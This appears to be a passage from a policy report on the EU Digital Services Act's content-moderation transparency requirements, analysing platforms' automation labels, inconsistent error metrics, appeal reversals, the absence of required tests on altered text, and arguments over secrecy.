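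Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, known as very large online platforms, must report every six months. Article 42 also requires them to break down their accuracy indicators by official language.

These Articles appear to be unchanged. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to laws on data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI, according to the European Parliament's *A Digital Omnibus*. In a report on the Act that month, the European Commission (2025) said it did not intend to reopen the legislation.

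The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) changed the format of the reports by introducing a template that platforms had to use from 1 July 2025. In it, platforms must report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", as quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, and explain how they calculated these figures.

### How much moderation platforms automate

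Platforms send their statements of reasons, without the posts themselves, to a public database. One field records whether the platform detected the content automatically and another whether it automated the decision, according to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million statements that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' reports.

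TikTok labelled 91% of its statements as fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99% as having partly automated decisions but no automated detection. X labelled almost none as involving automated detection or decisions, but it recorded nearly all its decisions on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible without automation.

The platforms' own reports often don't match the database. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their rules. These actions make up most moderation.

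| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report | Automated share in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | similar to the report |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | far lower than in the report |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | far lower than in the report |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | similar to the report |
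| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | far lower than in the report |
| X | none | 20.87 million | no comparison possible |

The spam exemption may explain part of the gap in the counts, since the reports have to cover all moderation and the database doesn't. It can't explain the discrepancy at Pinterest, where the two counts nearly match but the automation figures are far apart. X submits statements only about illegal content, so everything it removes under its own rules is missing from the database. Trujillo and colleagues couldn't determine the causes from the published data, but they suspect that different teams at X prepare the two sets of figures.

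The database is of little use for measuring how much text moderation is automated. LinkedIn labelled the content type of all its statements "other", and Pinterest labelled nearly all of its statements "Pin", which can mean an image or a video. X submitted about 218,000 statements, of which a few dozen concerned text and almost all the rest were labelled "synthetic media". TikTok filled in the content type most fully, but it is mainly a video service.

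### Error rates that describe different sets of posts

The reports' error figures look easier to compare, because every platform had to give the same three measures. However, those measures depend on which posts a platform tested. If accuracy A, precision P and recall r all come from the same set of posts, they also reveal the share p of that set that broke the rules. The wrong decisions consist of missed violations, p(1 − r), and wrongly flagged posts, pr(1 − P)/P. Together these must equal 1 − A, so

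p = (1 − A) / (1 − 2r + r/P).

The first three columns of figures below are from Trujillo and colleagues, and the last applies this formula, allowing for rounding.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
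| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

TikTok, X and Pinterest seem to have tested their systems on posts that mostly broke the rules, perhaps because those posts had already been flagged. If 96% of TikTok's test posts were violations, a program that flagged every post would have had 96% precision and 100% recall. TikTok's 97.6% precision would then be only slightly better than flagging everything, and it would be weak evidence of how the system handles ordinary videos.

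YouTube's recall means its automation caught about 3 in every 2,000 violations in user content. Its accuracy is still 98.92%, the same score a program would get on those posts if it never flagged anything. The recall is so low that it probably doesn't describe YouTube's moderation as a whole. For instance, YouTube may have counted every violation that a person helped to remove as one the automation missed.

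Snapchat's figures are inconsistent. Precision of 94% and recall of 95% on the same posts would mean accuracy of at least about 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have used different samples for different measures, or averaged results from several countries. Other platforms may have done the same, in which case the implied shares in the table are also wrong.

Comparisons by language are even harder. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for 7. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, so a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its content. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

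### Appeals as a measure of accuracy

The Act does not define "accuracy". *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by three Meta employees, points out that a platform could base its accuracy indicator on a sample of decisions that people recheck, on the outcome of complaints, or only on a description in words.

Successful complaints give only a minimum for the share of removals that were wrong, so an error rate based on them would usually be lower than one based on a sample of removals. A platform could also halve that rate by granting half as many complaints, without making fewer mistakes.

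The template's wording also creates a problem for recall, which depends on the violations a system missed. A sample of "automatically removed content" contains none of them, so a platform has to look at posts it left up, and the phrase doesn't make clear which ones.

Across all platforms, users made 165 million complaints in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of the decisions, or about 50 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026). Outside dispute bodies, which hear cases that users take further, overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation in general, but the platforms' reversals amount to a large number of admitted mistakes.

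*Accounting for Trust and Safety* proposes that platforms commit to a maximum error rate in advance. If a platform promised at most 3% and then reversed 47,000 of a million removals (4.7%), its own records would be enough to show that it had missed the target, without a sample. The paper concedes that companies might respond by choosing very easy targets.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy attributes the weakness of the figures to how the EU chose them. In its 2020 consultation, the Commission asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily, and the Act's final list is very similar. Most are counts of removals and complaints. Davy, a former data scientist at Canva, argues that platforms already calculate precision and recall internally and should have to publish them for human decisions too.

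### No required test on altered text

Neither Article 15 nor the template's list of measures requires results on text altered to evade a filter. A platform can therefore report 98% recall even if a simple alteration defeats its classifier. In Salman and colleagues' experiment, BERT missed more than half of the spam that contained lookalike letters, but a report would need to include only its result on ordinary spam. Even recall from a random sample of all posts wouldn't measure how easily someone could find a new way to evade the classifier.

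Under Article 34, the largest platforms must also assess each year risks such as the spread of illegal content, including how their moderation systems and deliberate manipulation of the service affect those risks. Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithms among the possible remedies. A platform could meet these duties partly by testing its own classifiers with disguised text, but neither Article specifies such a test or requires its results.

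Article 37 also requires a yearly independent audit. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the Act's most significant innovations because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms report. An auditor could ask for tests on altered text. But Davy finds that risk assessments and audit reports have so far rarely contained the figures outsiders would need to judge whether moderation works even on ordinary posts.

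### Accountability and secrecy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants stronger accountability than the Act provides. In 2020, it asked platforms to make their pandemic-era automation temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) accept that automation is now permanent, but say it should assist human moderators instead of replacing them. They say companies should regularly audit it for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. They also want people to decide appeals, whereas Article 20 requires only that people supervise these decisions.

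York and McSherry acknowledge that automation can spare moderators from viewing horrific material, but they oppose laws that effectively force platforms to automate.

York and McSherry cite a figure from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook. They write that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes the same percentage to human moderators, so it may not be an error rate for the algorithms alone. The figure presumably means that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist content were harmless, a precision of 23%, rather than that Facebook deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts.

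The figure is at least five years old and doesn't describe Meta's current models. But the reports EU law requires wouldn't reveal a similar problem today, because Article 42 covers only the official languages of member states. Arabic isn't one, although many people in the EU speak it.

Platforms have a good reason to keep some details of their filters secret. A spammer who knows the threshold, the blocked words and the signals from outside the text can design messages to evade them all, instead of testing one variant after another. Even a statement of reasons can help spammers by confirming that a filter caught a post, though the exemption for spam limits this risk.

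Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, a very large platform can remove information from its public risk and audit reports if publishing it could make the service seriously vulnerable, but it must give regulators the full version and explain why it removed the information. The European Commission refused to release the redacted parts of X's risk assessment. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration because the Commission had relied on a general presumption of secrecy without examining that particular report, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

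Platforms have a much weaker case for keeping error rates secret than for keeping a filter's workings secret. Users can learn from the precision figure for Polish or Arabic how often a platform wrongly removes posts in their language, and the figure is almost no help to spammers. Recall is more sensitive, since a low figure identifies a language in which the filter misses more, but it doesn't reveal which alterations will get a post through. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because the attack programs in many experiments needed only a classifier's outputs, and anyone with a spare account can see which posts stay up. A platform could give auditors the altered texts that defeated its filter and publish only the share that got through.
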